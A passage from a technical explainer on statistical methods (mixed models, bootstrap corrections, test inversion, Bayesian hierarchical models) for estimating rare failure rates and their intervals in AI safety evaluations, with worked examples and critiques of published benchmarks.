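The most prominent case for mixed-effects models in AI evaluation is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The researchers evaluated 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in many languages).

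They compared three ways of estimating a model's accuracy on the wider population of questions like those in the benchmark. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, shows similar point estimates from all three on GPQA-Diamond. A simple average over questions gave the widest intervals, an average that also uses repeated trials of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. NIST says this extra precision depends on extra assumptions and requires the mixed model to be well specified.

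The regression also showed differences between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on the task about small tables of data, while repeated attempts at the same question were less consistent on the task about whether arguments are logically valid. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the difficulty for the models.

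These are capability benchmarks with many right and wrong answers from 22 models, so they provide a lot of information about how questions differ. A safety suite that one model fails six times provides very little, and the mixed model may not give a narrower interval there. For the constructed suite, an interval for the average rate can be formed from every rate that some pair of β and σ produces with a log-likelihood within 1.92 of the maximum. This gives about 0.4% to 13%. The Wilson interval with the Dean-Pagano adjustment was 0.6% to 13.2%, so here the mixed model adds detail about scenarios but does not estimate the average rate more precisely.

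### The typical scenario is not the average

Misreading this model's intercept is a serious mistake near 0% or 100%. Converting β back to a probability gives the failure rate of a scenario whose shift is zero (the typical-scenario rate), whereas an evaluation's headline percentage estimates the average rate over all scenarios. The two rates differ because the shifts average to zero on the log-odds scale, but the changes they cause in probability generally don't.

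Take β = −5 and σ = 2. The typical-scenario rate is 1/(1 + e⁵) = 0.67%. A scenario with a shift of +2 fails 4.7% of the time and one with a shift of −2 fails 0.09% of the time. The first is 4.1 points above the typical scenario and the second only 0.6 points below it, so their average is well above 0.67%. Averaging over the whole distribution requires another integral:

average rate = ∫ p(u) f(u) du

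Numerical integration gives an average rate of 3.2%, nearly five times the typical-scenario rate. Almost a third of that average comes from the worst 2.3% of scenarios, whose random effects are more than two standard deviations above zero. A random suite of 20 scenarios has a 63% chance of containing none of them.

A common shortcut avoids the integral by dividing the intercept by √(1 + 0.346σ²) and converting the result to a probability. Here that gives −5/1.54 = −3.24, or 3.8%. This is much closer than the estimate from the intercept alone, but still almost a fifth too high. Numerical integration takes only a few lines of code, so there is little reason to use the shortcut.

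Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, show that medical researchers have made the same mistake when predicting patients' risks. They simulated training sets of 1,000 patients from 20 hospitals and predicted outcomes in the hospitals left out. With a latent ICC of 0.3, setting the shifts to zero made the average predicted risk too low and the spread of predictions too wide. Integrating over the shifts removed both errors. The shortcut also worked well, but outcomes in that simulation were common. The shortcut's error in the example above arises because the outcome is rare and the spread is large.

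A confidence interval for the rate in a typical scenario can't be used for the average rate across scenarios. Suppose the intercept of −5 has a standard error of 0.5, so its 95% interval runs from about −6 to −4. Converted to probabilities, this is 0.25% to 1.8%, which excludes the estimated average rate of 3.2%. If σ were known to be exactly 2, the interval for the average rate would be 1.4% to 6.8%. In practice σ is also an estimate, so the correct interval is wider.

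Real data on rare events show the same gap. *Incidence Proportions From Random-Effects Meta-Analyses of Rare Events With Large Cluster Heterogeneity* (Dexter, Sondekoppam and Bayman, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies of nerve injury after ultrasound-guided anaesthetic nerve blocks. Many of the studies recorded no injuries. One fitted model gave an injury rate of 0.61% in the median study (95% interval 0.34% to 1.07%) and 2.17% on average across studies (1.06% to 3.27%). Both results are correct. Dexter and colleagues advise researchers to choose the one that suits their question and say which they are reporting.

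For a safety evaluation, the average rate is usually the right choice. The typical-scenario rate describes the scenarios where the model does well and leaves out those where it does poorly, which testers are looking for. It is also much harder to estimate. The table gives three pairs of values that fit the constructed suite almost equally well.

| Intercept β | Standard deviation σ | Log-likelihood below the maximum | Typical-scenario rate | Average rate |
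|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25% | 2.6% |
| −7.9 | 3.7 | 0 | 0.04% | 2.8% |
| −10 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.005% | 3.0% |

The average rate stays close to the observed 3% in every row, while the typical-scenario rate changes by a factor of more than 50. Eighteen scenarios had no failures in ten prompts each, which isn't enough data to distinguish a failure rate of 0.25% from one of 0.005%. A developer who quoted the best-fitting intercept as the model's failure rate would report 0.04% for a model that failed 3% of the prompts.

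Comparisons between conditions have a similar problem. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant on 401 prompts from two safety and bias benchmarks, through ChatGPT's website and through the API, with and without web search. They ran each prompt three times per condition. To account for the repetition, they fitted logistic models with a random intercept for each prompt and reported odds ratios with 95% Wald intervals.

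On the SafetyBench questions without search, accuracy was 88.5% through the programming interface and 85.9% on the website. These rates give an odds ratio of 0.79, but the mixed model gives 0.53 (0.30 to 0.92). The model's ratio is further from 1 because it compares the odds on the same prompt, while the raw rates average over prompts. By the shortcut above, a gap this large implies that the log-odds vary across prompts with a standard deviation of roughly 4.

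On the same prompt, the odds of a correct answer were roughly half as high on the website, and the probability of one was 2.6 points lower on average. Encarnación and colleagues write that the website's answers were "roughly half as likely" to be correct, which, taken literally, would mean an accuracy near 44%.

To report an average rate from a mixed model, the analyst therefore has to compute the average and its interval together. A study in historical demography, *Mothers with higher twinning propensity had lower fertility in pre-industrial Europe*, does this by averaging its predictions over the fitted distribution of random effects and taking the intervals from a bootstrap of that same average. *Talked Out of the Truth* uses a mixed model to test differences between conditions and a cluster bootstrap over items to get the intervals around its rates. This avoids the problem with the intercept,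 because the reported rates aren't computed from it.

### When the shifts are not normal

The regression assumes that the scenarios' shifts are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a safety suite. An AI model may have learned to refuse nearly everything but have a few specific gaps, such as one role-play framing that gets past its training. The scenarios would then form two groups, with most almost never failing and a few failing often, and a normal distribution can't describe this because it has only one peak.

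How much a wrong shape matters depends on what is being estimated. McCulloch and Neuhaus (2011), in *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution*, reviewed the theory and the simulations and defended the normal assumption for most purposes. Estimates of how a covariate changes the odds are highly robust to the assumed shape. When they fitted four shapes of random effect to data on high blood pressure in 1,378 women over four visits, the coefficient for the trend over visits stayed between 0.84 and 0.87. The intercept moved more, from −4.28 with a normal distribution to −3.96 with an exponential one.

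This robustness does not extend to the intercept and the mean, which an evaluator needs to estimate a failure rate. McCulloch and Neuhaus cite work that found errors of 20% or more in the intercept when the true distribution was a skewed gamma. For an intercept of −5, a 10% error is half a unit of log-odds, which changes the odds of failure by a factor of 1.65. The claim in their paper's title, "Why Getting It Wrong May Not Matter", therefore applies much more to comparisons between conditions than to a single rate near 0%.

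Mild departures from the assumed shape reduce the interval's coverage only slightly. Dexter and colleagues simulated 60 clusters with a true median rate of 5%. When the fitted model had the correct shape, its 95% intervals covered the true median 94.7% of the time. A model that assumed normality on a slightly different scale, the probit, covered the median 92.5% of the time and the average 91.6%. They also cite simulations of 30 clusters at a rate of 1%, with coverage of at least 93%. Those clusters had a harmonic mean of at least 219 patients each, so a typical data set had dozens of events. Neither simulation included the worrying case, in which the clusters form two separate groups.

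A mixture model describes that case directly. It assumes that each scenario is weak with some probability and sound otherwise, with a separate failure rate for each type. Fitted to the constructed suite, it estimates that 5% of scenarios are weak, with a failure rate of about 50%, and that the rest have a rate of about 0.5%. Its log-likelihood is 1.0 higher than the normal model's, but it has one more parameter. Akaike's information criterion, which penalizes extra parameters, is the same for both models to within 0.1.

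The data therefore give no reason to prefer either shape. Under the mixture, the average rate is 3.0%, close to the normal model's 2.8%, but the rate in an ordinary scenario is 0.5%, more than ten times the normal model's 0.04%. The average depends much less on the choice of shape, which is another reason to report it.

Checks of fit provide limited help. McCulloch and Neuhaus warn that plots of the estimated shifts are an unreliable test of normality, because the estimates tend to take the shape assumed in the model. A better check is to compare the data with the fitted model's predictions. For the constructed suite, the normal model predicts 18.0 scenarios without a failure, which matches the observed 18. The mixture would also pass this check, because 20 scenarios with six failures contain too little information to reveal a wrong shape. NIST lists the ability to check assumptions as an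 advantage of mixed models, and this is true with 22 models and thousands of answers.

No choice of shape helps if the suite happens to miss the weak scenarios, as in the example from the previous section. With a single failure in 200 prompts, the likelihood is highest at σ = 0, so the mixed model reduces to independent trials. Its interval is then too narrow, like the one based on the design effect.

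An analyst who doubts the assumed distribution of random effects can leave them out. Weidener and colleagues did this in their main comparison of refusals between developers, using an ordinary logistic regression with clustered standard errors, partly because it requires no such assumption. They add that prompts accounted for only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes. The method suits that comparison, but it gives no scenario-level estimates and, like Miller's clustered standard error, needs a fairly large number of clusters.

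### Coefficients that run to infinity

The other objection is that the model may have no finite estimate for the coefficient of a group without failures. Suppose a suite covers seven languages, the model includes a coefficient for each, and no prompt in German fails. Lowering the German coefficient always raises the likelihood, since a rate closer to zero fits zero failures better. Statisticians call this separation, and it is common near the bounds because small groups often have no failures.

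Software doesn't always report that an estimate is infinite. The fitting routine stops at some large number where the likelihood is almost flat. Sterzinger and Kosmidis demonstrate this with 80 observations of sea stars attacking coral, after removing one atypical observation. Two standard optimisation routines gave intercepts of 15.88 and 15.37 with standard errors of about 10, although the true maximum is at infinity. A Wald interval from such output is meaningless. The estimated variance between clusters can also be zero or infinite.

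Safety evaluations have usually responded by leaving out the groups concerned, which are the ones with the best results. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a multilingual safety test of models that use tools, fitted a logistic regression with a coefficient for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had no harmful outcomes, so the regression excluded them, and its estimates of what makes harmful behaviour more likely apply only to the other 27 models. Encarnación and colleagues had a milder form of the problem, because the model declined to answer in only six of 4,812 responses. They counted these cases but did not model them.

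A penalty on extreme coefficients keeps the estimates finite. David Firth proposed the best-known penalty in 1993. It adds a term to the log-likelihood, and this term falls without limit as any coefficient goes to infinity. For a single rate without random shifts, this amounts to adding half a failure and half a pass to the data. Sterzinger and Kosmidis extend the idea to mixed models by applying a Firth-type penalty to the coefficients and another penalty to the random-effect variances. They scale both so that their influence shrinks as the amount of data grows. In the sea-star data, their method gives an intercept of 8.05 with a standard error of 3.21.

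They tested the method on 10,000 simulated data sets. Ordinary maximum likelihood had problems in 9% of them, while the penalised method gave usable estimates in all of them. They also tried the default normal and t priors of another R package, which likewise keep the coefficients finite. These priors pulled the estimates too strongly toward zero, and the resulting Wald intervals missed the true coefficients too often. The results under these priors also depended on the arbitrary choice of which treatment served as the reference category. Changing it moved the estimated size of the same difference from 4.73 to 5.75. Two evaluators could therefore reach different conclusions from the same data because their software ordered the languages differently.

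Penalties work well when one group has no failures and the others have some, because the other groups still determine the overall level and the spread between scenarios. When no group has any failures, the estimate comes from the penalty alone. For the seven models that refused all 75 positive-control prompts in RefusalBench, Firth's penalty gives a failure rate of 0.5/76, or 0.66%, if one ignores the templates. The softer scaling that Sterzinger and Kosmidis recommend gives 0.15%, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two.

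*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, had one arm with no events in 600 responses. Ordinary logistic regression produced only artefacts of separation, so the study sensibly reports a Clopper-Pearson bound and the rule of three for that arm instead.

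## What the bootstrap corrects and what it cannot

The bootstrap measures how much an estimate varies across many artificial data sets, so it needs no formula for the standard error. This makes it appealing for mixed-effects logistic models, whose standard errors are unreliable when failures are rare. But "bootstrap-corrected" can refer to at least four operations, and each breaks down differently when a suite has few or no failures.

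### Four different corrections

One use of the bootstrap is to remove bias from an estimate. If the bootstrap estimates average less than the original estimate, the original is probably too low by about the same amount, so the analyst adds the difference back:

corrected estimate = 2 × estimate − bootstrap mean

*Bootstrap Confidence Intervals* (DiCiccio and Efron, 1996) gives an example using immune-cell counts from 20 patients in an HIV drug trial, taken before treatment and a year later. DiCiccio and Efron estimated the largest eigenvalue of the counts' covariance matrix, a measure of how much the counts vary, at 1.68. The mean of 2,000 bootstrap estimates was 1.61, which is 0.07 lower. Adding 0.07 to the original estimate to correct for this bias would give 1.75, but would not provide an interval.

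The bootstrap can also supply the standard error in place of a formula. Here that standard error is 0.52, the standard deviation of the 2,000 bootstrap estimates. *Nonparametric Inference Framework for Time-dependent Epidemic Models* (2024) calls an interval built this way a normal interval because, like a Wald interval, it extends the same number of standard errors to each side.

Percentile methods drop that symmetry. The simplest 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap estimates. The BCa interval (bias-corrected and accelerated) uses other percentiles, at the levels

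Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the normal distribution function and z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. The bias constant z₀ depends on the share of bootstrap estimates that lie below the original one, and is zero if that share is half. The acceleration a measures how fast the standard error changes as the true value changes. Analysts usually estimate it by leaving out one observation at a time. In the HIV example, z₀ was 0.226 and a was 0.105, so the 90% interval used the 15.7th and 99.5th percentiles instead of the 5th and 95th. It ran from 1.10 to 3.18, while the symmetric interval ran from 0.80 to 2.55.

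Calibration adjusts the nominal confidence level instead. The analyst simulates data from a fitted model, where the true value is known, and counts how often a nominal 95% interval contains it. If only 90% of the intervals do, the analyst raises the nominal level, perhaps to 97% or 98%, until coverage in the simulations reaches 95%.

### Three ways to resample a suite

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole scenarios. For the constructed suite, it draws 20 scenarios with replacement, keeps all ten results of each, computes the average failure rate and repeats this thousands of times. To get the logistic model's average rate instead, an analyst refits the model to each resample and integrates over the shifts.

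We can calculate the bootstrap distribution of the observed rate exactly because only two scenarios have failures. If a resample contains A copies of the scenario with five failures and B copies of the scenario with one, its failure rate is (5A + B)/200. Each draw misses both scenarios with probability 0.9, so a resample contains no failures with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The 2.5th percentile is therefore 0%, and the 97.5th is 8.5%. The logistic model has no finite intercept when a resample has no failures, which happens in about one refit in eight. The average rate in those refits still has a sensible limit of zero.

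The hierarchical bootstrap also resamples within scenarios. After drawing 20 scenarios, it draws ten results with replacement from each. A copy of the bad scenario can have from zero to ten failures, with an average of five. This step raises the share of resamples without failures to 18% and the upper limit to about 9%.

The parametric bootstrap generates new suites from the fitted model, which has an estimated intercept of −7.9 and standard deviation of 3.7. For each suite, it draws 20 new shifts from the fitted normal distribution, generates ten results per scenario, refits the model and computes the average rate. The fitted model gives each scenario a 90% chance of having no failures, so again about 12% of the simulated suites have none. Each simulated suite's observed rate is usually close to its refitted average, and using the observed rates instead gives an interval from 0% to about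 9.5%.

*On the Assessment of Bootstrap Intervals for Samples of Fixed Size* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2024) points out that the parametric bootstrap and the ordinary bootstrap are the same procedure for independent pass-or-fail results. When prompts are grouped in scenarios, the two differ only in how they represent variation between scenarios.

All three bootstrap upper limits are well below the adjusted Wilson interval's upper limit of 13.2%. For the cluster and hierarchical versions, one reason is that the data contain only two failing scenarios. A resample can repeat or omit these two, but it can't add a scenario that fails for a different reason. The parametric bootstrap can generate scenarios with any failure rate, yet its upper limit is barely higher than the other two.

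The other reason is that all three show how much the estimate would vary if the true rate were about 3%, but an upper limit should depend on how much it would vary at a higher rate, such as 12%. Near zero, the variance grows with the rate. Six failures could be an unlucky result at a true rate of 1% or a lucky one at 12%, and the percentile interval doesn't account for the second case.

### What the corrections do for the constructed suite

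Bias correction doesn't change the estimated failure rate here, because the resampled rates average exactly 3.0%. It does harm when applied to the logistic intercept. One refit in eight has an intercept of minus infinity, so the bootstrap intercepts have no finite mean. Software that stops those refits at some large negative number will produce a mean, but the stopping rule determines its value.

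Using the standard deviation of the cluster bootstrap rates as the standard error doesn't change the normal interval either, which is still −1.8% to 7.8%. That standard deviation is 2.5 points, exactly the clustered standard error from the first view, because both come from summing the same squared deviations.

BCa widens the interval, but the result depends on how the software handles ties. About 14% of the resampled rates equal the original estimate of 3.0%. DiCiccio and Efron count only the rates strictly below the original, which here are 49% of the total. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), which surveys intervals for medical AI, also counts the ties, raising the share to 64%. With an acceleration of 0.145, the interval is 0% to 11% without the ties and 0.5% to 16% with them. The 16% limit is the 99.993rd percentile of the resampled rates, so with 10,000 resamples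 it is close to the largest rate drawn.

| Method, for 6 failures in 200 | 95% interval for the average rate |
|---|---|
| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | 0% to 8.5% |
| Hierarchical bootstrap, percentiles | 0% to about 9% |
| Parametric bootstrap, percentiles | 0% to about 9.5% |
| Cluster bootstrap, normal interval | −1.8% to 7.8% |
| Cluster bootstrap, BCa without ties | 0% to 11% |
| Cluster bootstrap, BCa with ties | 0.5% to 16% |
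| Wilson with Dean-Pagano adjustment | 0.6% to 13.2% |

In theory, BCa should be much better than a normal interval, because its one-sided coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/n rather than 1/√n (DiCiccio and Efron). But the proof requires nearly continuous data, and a count of failures can only be a whole number. *Confidence Intervals for Seroprevalence* (DiCiccio, Romano and colleagues, 2021) notes that single outcomes of a binomial variable have probabilities of order 1/√n, which is as large as the error that BCa is supposed to remove.

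They tested this on an early coronavirus antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California. Of 3,300 people, 50 tested positive, and the estimated infection rate was 1.2% after correcting for test errors. The correction used a control sample of 401 older blood samples, only two of which had tested positive. In simulations with these sample sizes and rates, the nominal 95% percentile and BCa intervals both had 89.5% coverage, slightly less than the 90.4% of a Wald-type interval. The large survey did not prevent this shortfall because the estimate also depended on the two positives in the control sample.

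Calibration can't raise the percentile interval's coverage above about 88% in the constructed suite. About 12% of the suites simulated from the fitted model have no failures, and for those the cluster bootstrap interval is the single point 0%, even at a nominal level of 99% or 99.9%. That interval misses the model's failure rate, which is above 0%.

The problem gets worse as the true rate falls. Wang and colleagues use exact probabilities instead of simulation to show that, for independent trials, the bootstrap interval's coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 0% or 100%, whatever the sample size. This happens because nearly every data set has no failures when the rate is low enough.

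### Adding an artificial cluster

Anglin proposes adding one failure and one pass to the data before resampling, so that the bootstrap samples can vary. In clustered data, these two artificial results form an extra cluster, called the pseudo-cluster. With 20 original clusters, the analyst then draws 21 clusters from 21 and computes the percentiles as usual.

For independent data, this works well within the range Anglin tested. Coverage was at or above 95% for true rates up to 0.95. However, BCa still fell short at a rate of 0.95 with fewer than 75 trials. Adding two failures and two passes overcorrected, and the intervals often missed the true rate because they were too pessimistic.

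The results for clustered data are more mixed. In Anglin's simulation with about 30 texts per person, the plain cluster bootstrap never reached 95% coverage and stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. At 20 people, the pseudo-cluster version reached 91.7%, while the hierarchical version and the fully adjusted Agresti-Coull interval both reached 94.7%.

The hierarchical version succeeded partly by coincidence. Differences between people's observed rates already include the random variation within each person's texts, so resampling the texts counts that variation twice. In Anglin's population, with 30 texts per person, this increases the variance by about 20% and makes the interval about 10% wider. With 20 people, an interval that ignores the uncertainty in its standard error is about 10% too narrow, so the two errors nearly cancel. With three texts per person, the double counting increases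 the variance by almost half, which helps explain why the hierarchical version was too conservative there and the pseudo-cluster version of the cluster bootstrap did better.

Anglin therefore recommends that version when there are about three texts per person. For larger clusters, Anglin recommends the hierarchical bootstrap only for measures that have no adjusted binomial formula, such as the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error.

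Half of the pseudo-cluster's results are failures, so it pulls every estimate toward 50%. This matters little when the true failure rate is 10%, as in Anglin's clustered simulation, but it is a drawback for safety evaluations with rates nearer 0% or 100%. In the constructed suite, it moves the centre from 3.0% to 3.5%. The interval becomes 0% to 9.3%, and its upper limit is still well below that of the adjusted Wilson interval.

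When the true rate is below 1%, the artificial failure can outweigh the data. Suppose the true rate is 0.1% and a suite of 20 scenarios with ten prompts each has no failures, as most such suites would. The resampled rates then average about 0.5%, five times the true rate. The upper limit is 1.6%, and it comes entirely from copies of the artificial failure. With 100 prompts per scenario, the upper limit would drop to 0.17%, because the pseudo-cluster would be a smaller part of the total. But the suite would still cover only 20 scenarios, so the tenfold drop in the upper limit is unjustified when failures cluster within scenarios.

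Pseudo-data can also make an interval worse if the procedure adds them twice. Wang and colleagues tested a bootstrap that starts from the centre of the Wilson interval and recomputes that centre in every resample, so each resampled estimate moves toward 50% twice. With 100 trials and 10,000 resamples, its coverage, averaged over all true rates, was 87.3% at the nominal 95% level and 84.0% at the 99.9% level. Coverage fell at the higher level because the Wilson centre includes more pseudo-data as the confidence level rises.

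### Bootstrap intervals in published evaluations

RefusalBench (Weidener and colleagues) also bootstraps the refusal rate for each model on each prompt, drawing 10,000 resamples from the five runs. If all five runs agree, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. This would happen on all 15 positive-control prompts for the seven models that refused every one. With no failures in five runs, a Wilson interval for the failure rate extends to 43%, which better describes what five runs can establish about one prompt. If one of the five runs fails, the bootstrap interval for the failure rate widens to 0% to 60%.

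Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Detection*, resample at a more appropriate level, the scenario family. Their benchmark tests whether language models protect renters from housing scams. It has 20 families, each with 12 scam conversations and three legitimate ones. They resample whole families with replacement 10,000 times and use percentiles of the results as the interval limits. They warn that the intervals "should not be interpreted as population-level deployment guarantees".

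Resampling families accounts for the clustering but not for the rate's limits at 0% and 100%. Qwen2.5-7B raised no alarm in any of the 240 scam conversations or the 60 legitimate ones, and the results report both rates as 0.0% with an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. These intervals correctly show that the 20 families did not differ, but they are far too narrow as 95% confidence intervals.

GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each raised one false alarm in the 60 legitimate conversations, a rate of 1.7% with a reported interval of 0% to 5.0%. Given that rate, the upper limit depends only on the number of families. The family with the false alarm appears at most twice in 92% of resamples and at most three times in 98%. So whenever all failures fall in one of 20 equal clusters, the upper limit is three times the observed rate. In the earlier example of a suite that happened to miss its weak scenarios,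 one failure in 200 would give an upper limit of 1.5%. This is further below the true rate of 3.5% than the adjusted Wilson limit of 2.9%.

Xu and colleagues also leave out one family at a time and recompute each result, a simple check that deserves wider use. In the constructed suite, leaving out the bad scenario would lower the failure rate from 3.0% to 0.5%, which shows how much the rate depends on one scenario.

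*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training on harmful data can make a model misbehave more broadly, also resamples clusters rather than individual responses. For some rates, only the overall result for 670 responses had survived, so the researchers could not use a cluster bootstrap. They instead computed a Wilson interval with a sample size of 52, the number of prompts. They treat this as a fallback, but it has an advantage over the bootstrap for rates near 0%, because the interval keeps a positive width when no failures occur.

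### Test inversion by simulation

Simulation can still produce a sound interval near 0% if it starts from candidate rates instead of the estimated rate. This approach is called the test-inversion bootstrap. To find the upper limit for the constructed suite, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a candidate average rate, such as 10%.
2. Set the standard deviation of the scenario shifts, and find the intercept that gives this average rate.
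3. Simulate many suites of 20 scenarios with ten prompts each.
4. Reject the candidate if fewer than 2.5% of the simulated suites have six failures or fewer.

The upper limit is the smallest candidate that the test rejects. The lower limit comes from the same procedure with "six failures or more". Clopper and Pearson's interval is built the same way, but uses binomial probabilities instead of simulated suites.

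With the standard deviation fixed at its fitted value of 3.7, about 3% of suites have six or fewer failures when the average failure rate is 12.8%, and about 2% do when it is 13.8%. The upper limit is therefore roughly 13.3%. The lower limit is about 0.3%. The upper limit nearly matches that of the adjusted Wilson interval, although the two methods share almost no steps.

Unlike the other bootstrap methods, test inversion doesn't produce an interval that collapses to a single point when there are no failures. A parametric bootstrap from an estimated rate of zero can only simulate suites without failures. Test inversion also simulates suites at failure rates such as 1%, 5% and 10%, and its interval includes every rate at which a suite without failures would be reasonably common. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2017) cites a proof that, for certain time-series models, test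 inversion has correct coverage across the whole range of true values, even though the estimator behaves differently in different parts of it. In the antibody survey, DiCiccio and colleagues found that test inversion's coverage was close to 95%, though sometimes slightly below.

The weak point is that the analyst has to assume a value for the spread between scenarios to run the simulation. Carpenter (1999), in *Test inversion bootstrap confidence intervals*, showed that with additional unknowns like this, the coverage error shrinks only as 1/√n, no faster than for a standard interval. Dividing the estimate by its standard error improves this to 1/n, but that is impossible in a suite without failures, where the standard error is zero.

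DiCiccio and colleagues describe a safer option: reject a candidate rate only if the test rejects it for every possible value of the other unknowns. This guarantees coverage if the form of the model is right, but it makes the intervals longer. For the constructed suite, allowing any standard deviation raises the upper limit to about 17%. The worst case is close to an ICC of 1, where the 200 results provide little more information than 20 independent results would.

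Computing time is a smaller obstacle. *Efficient Construction of Test-Inversion Confidence Intervals Using Quantile Regression* (2016) notes that test inversion works with any parametric model one can simulate from, but takes a lot of computation because each candidate value needs its own simulations. This is fast if the analysis only counts failures in each simulated suite, but slow if it refits a mixed model to each one. R Documentation's *tibber {distillery}* describes a function that searches for the interval's limits step by step instead of trying every candidate value on a grid.

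## Third view: a Bayesian hierarchical model

Fitting a mixed-effects model gives a single estimate of the spread between scenarios, even when very different values fit almost as well. A Bayesian hierarchical model weights all of those values instead. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates and spreads, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed results. The product, rescaled to sum to one, is the posterior. A 95% credible interval usually runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior for the failure rate.

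Supporters give three reasons to prefer a Bayesian hierarchical model when rates are near 0% or 100%. The interval can't extend below 0% or above 100%, because every value in the posterior is a possible rate. The interval also reflects uncertainty about how much rates vary across scenarios, because it averages over the possible values of that spread. Finally, a scenario that always passes or always fails doesn't cause a numerical breakdown, because such a result has a well-defined probability under the model and a proper prior keeps the estimates finite.

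### The beta-binomial model

Bowyer and colleagues propose a model with only two unknowns, the average rate θ and a number d that controls how similar the scenarios are. They write it for successes, but it is symmetric and works equally well for failures:

θ ~ Beta(1, 1) and d ~ Gamma(1, 1)

θₜ ~ Beta( dθ, d(1 − θ) )

Each result in scenario t is a failure with probability θₜ, the scenario's failure rate. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The scenario rates have mean θ, so the model estimates the average rate directly and has no intercept that could be misread. The ICC is 1/(1 + d), so a small d means strong clustering.

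Nobody needs to estimate the θₜ, because they integrate out exactly. The probability of y failures among N results in a scenario is

P(y | θ, d) = C(N, y) × B( y + dθ, N − y + d(1 − θ) ) / B( dθ, d(1 − θ) )

where C(N, y) is the number of ways to choose y results from N and B is the beta function. With θ = 3% and d = 1, the probability of five failures in ten prompts is 0.6%. If prompts failed independently at 3%, it would be about five in a million.

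The computation uses importance sampling, which draws candidates from a convenient distribution and then reweights them:

1. Draw 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors.
2. For each pair, compute the probability of the observed count in every scenario and multiply these probabilities together. The product is the pair's weight.
3. Divide the weights by their sum.
4. Draw 10,000 values of θ with replacement from the original ones, with probabilities equal to the weights.
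5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the new values.

This takes about a dozen lines of Python and runs in a fraction of a second. We integrated over both unknowns numerically instead of sampling. For the constructed suite, with six failures in 200, the model gives an interval of about 1.0% to 15.5%, compared with 0.6% to 13.2% for the adjusted Wilson interval. The posterior median is about 5%, well above the observed 3%, because the uniform prior pulls the estimate toward 50% and clustered data carry less information to offset it.

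Sampling from the prior is inefficient when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Of 10,000 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, about 100 are below 1% and about 10 are below 0.1%. If the true rate is that low, the interval's limits depend on only a few draws. An analyst can use many more draws or, since there are only two unknowns, evaluate the posterior on a fine grid.

### The clustered simulation

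Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions grouped into tasks. Only the clustered Bayesian interval reached its nominal coverage at every sample size, from 3 to 100 questions. The clustered Wald interval and the methods that ignore the grouping had less than nominal coverage in small samples.

For the Bayesian interval, however, this result was guaranteed, because the simulation drew θ and d from the same priors that the analysis used and generated the results from the same model. When the priors and model match, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time on average. The simulation is good evidence that the other intervals fail on strongly clustered data, but it could show little about the Bayesian interval except errors in the computation.

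Their checks with mismatched priors are more informative. They kept the uniform prior in the analysis but drew the true rates from distributions centred near 17%, 50% and 83%, and the clustered Bayesian interval's coverage stayed close to ideal. Coverage was similar when they fixed the true rate at 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95 and simulated 3,000 data sets for each. The uniform prior therefore does little harm to coverage in this range.

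But these checks include almost no rates within five percentage points of a bound, so they provide little evidence about a failure rate of 0.5%. They also barely cover weak clustering, where scenarios differ only slightly. Even when the true rate was fixed, the simulation drew d from the same Gamma(1, 1) prior that the analysis assumed. Under that prior, the ICC is below 0.2 less than 2% of the time and below 0.1 about once in 8,000 draws.

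### HiBayES

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general framework and a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The framework uses a logistic model with as many nested levels as the evaluation has. In one example, each subdomain's log-odds equal its domain's log-odds plus a random shift, each domain's equal its language model's plus a random shift, and each language model's equal an overall value plus a random shift. The shifts at each level have their own spread, and each spread has a prior.

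This structure produces partial pooling, as a mixed-effects model does, but at every level at once. It pulls the estimated rate for a subdomain with few results toward the rate for its domain, and the rate for a domain toward the language model's overall rate. The software samples from the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a long random walk through the possible parameter values that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Analysts run four of these walks, called chains, and check that their results agree.

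The framework also includes formal model comparison using the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC), which estimates how well a fitted model would predict new data and penalises flexibility. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a laboratory trial, also compared models. It fitted independent and hierarchical models to the same results and chose a hierarchical one by leave-one-out cross-validation.

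The example closest to our problem is GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models on it, with about ten attempts per task at each setting, for a total of 11,650 results. On most tasks the models succeeded every time or failed every time. An ordinary binomial version of the hierarchical model fitted this pattern poorly. A beta-binomial version, which gives each count its own success probability, had a better WAIC. *HiBayES*, a web summary from the UK AI Security Institute, describes this as a case the framework "effectively handled".

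The example shows that the computation still works when every attempt at a task succeeds or every attempt fails, but it can't show the intervals' coverage because nobody knows the true rates. GAIA also had many tasks at both extremes and thousands of results from which to infer the pattern, whereas only two scenarios in the constructed suite have any failures.

### Two safety studies

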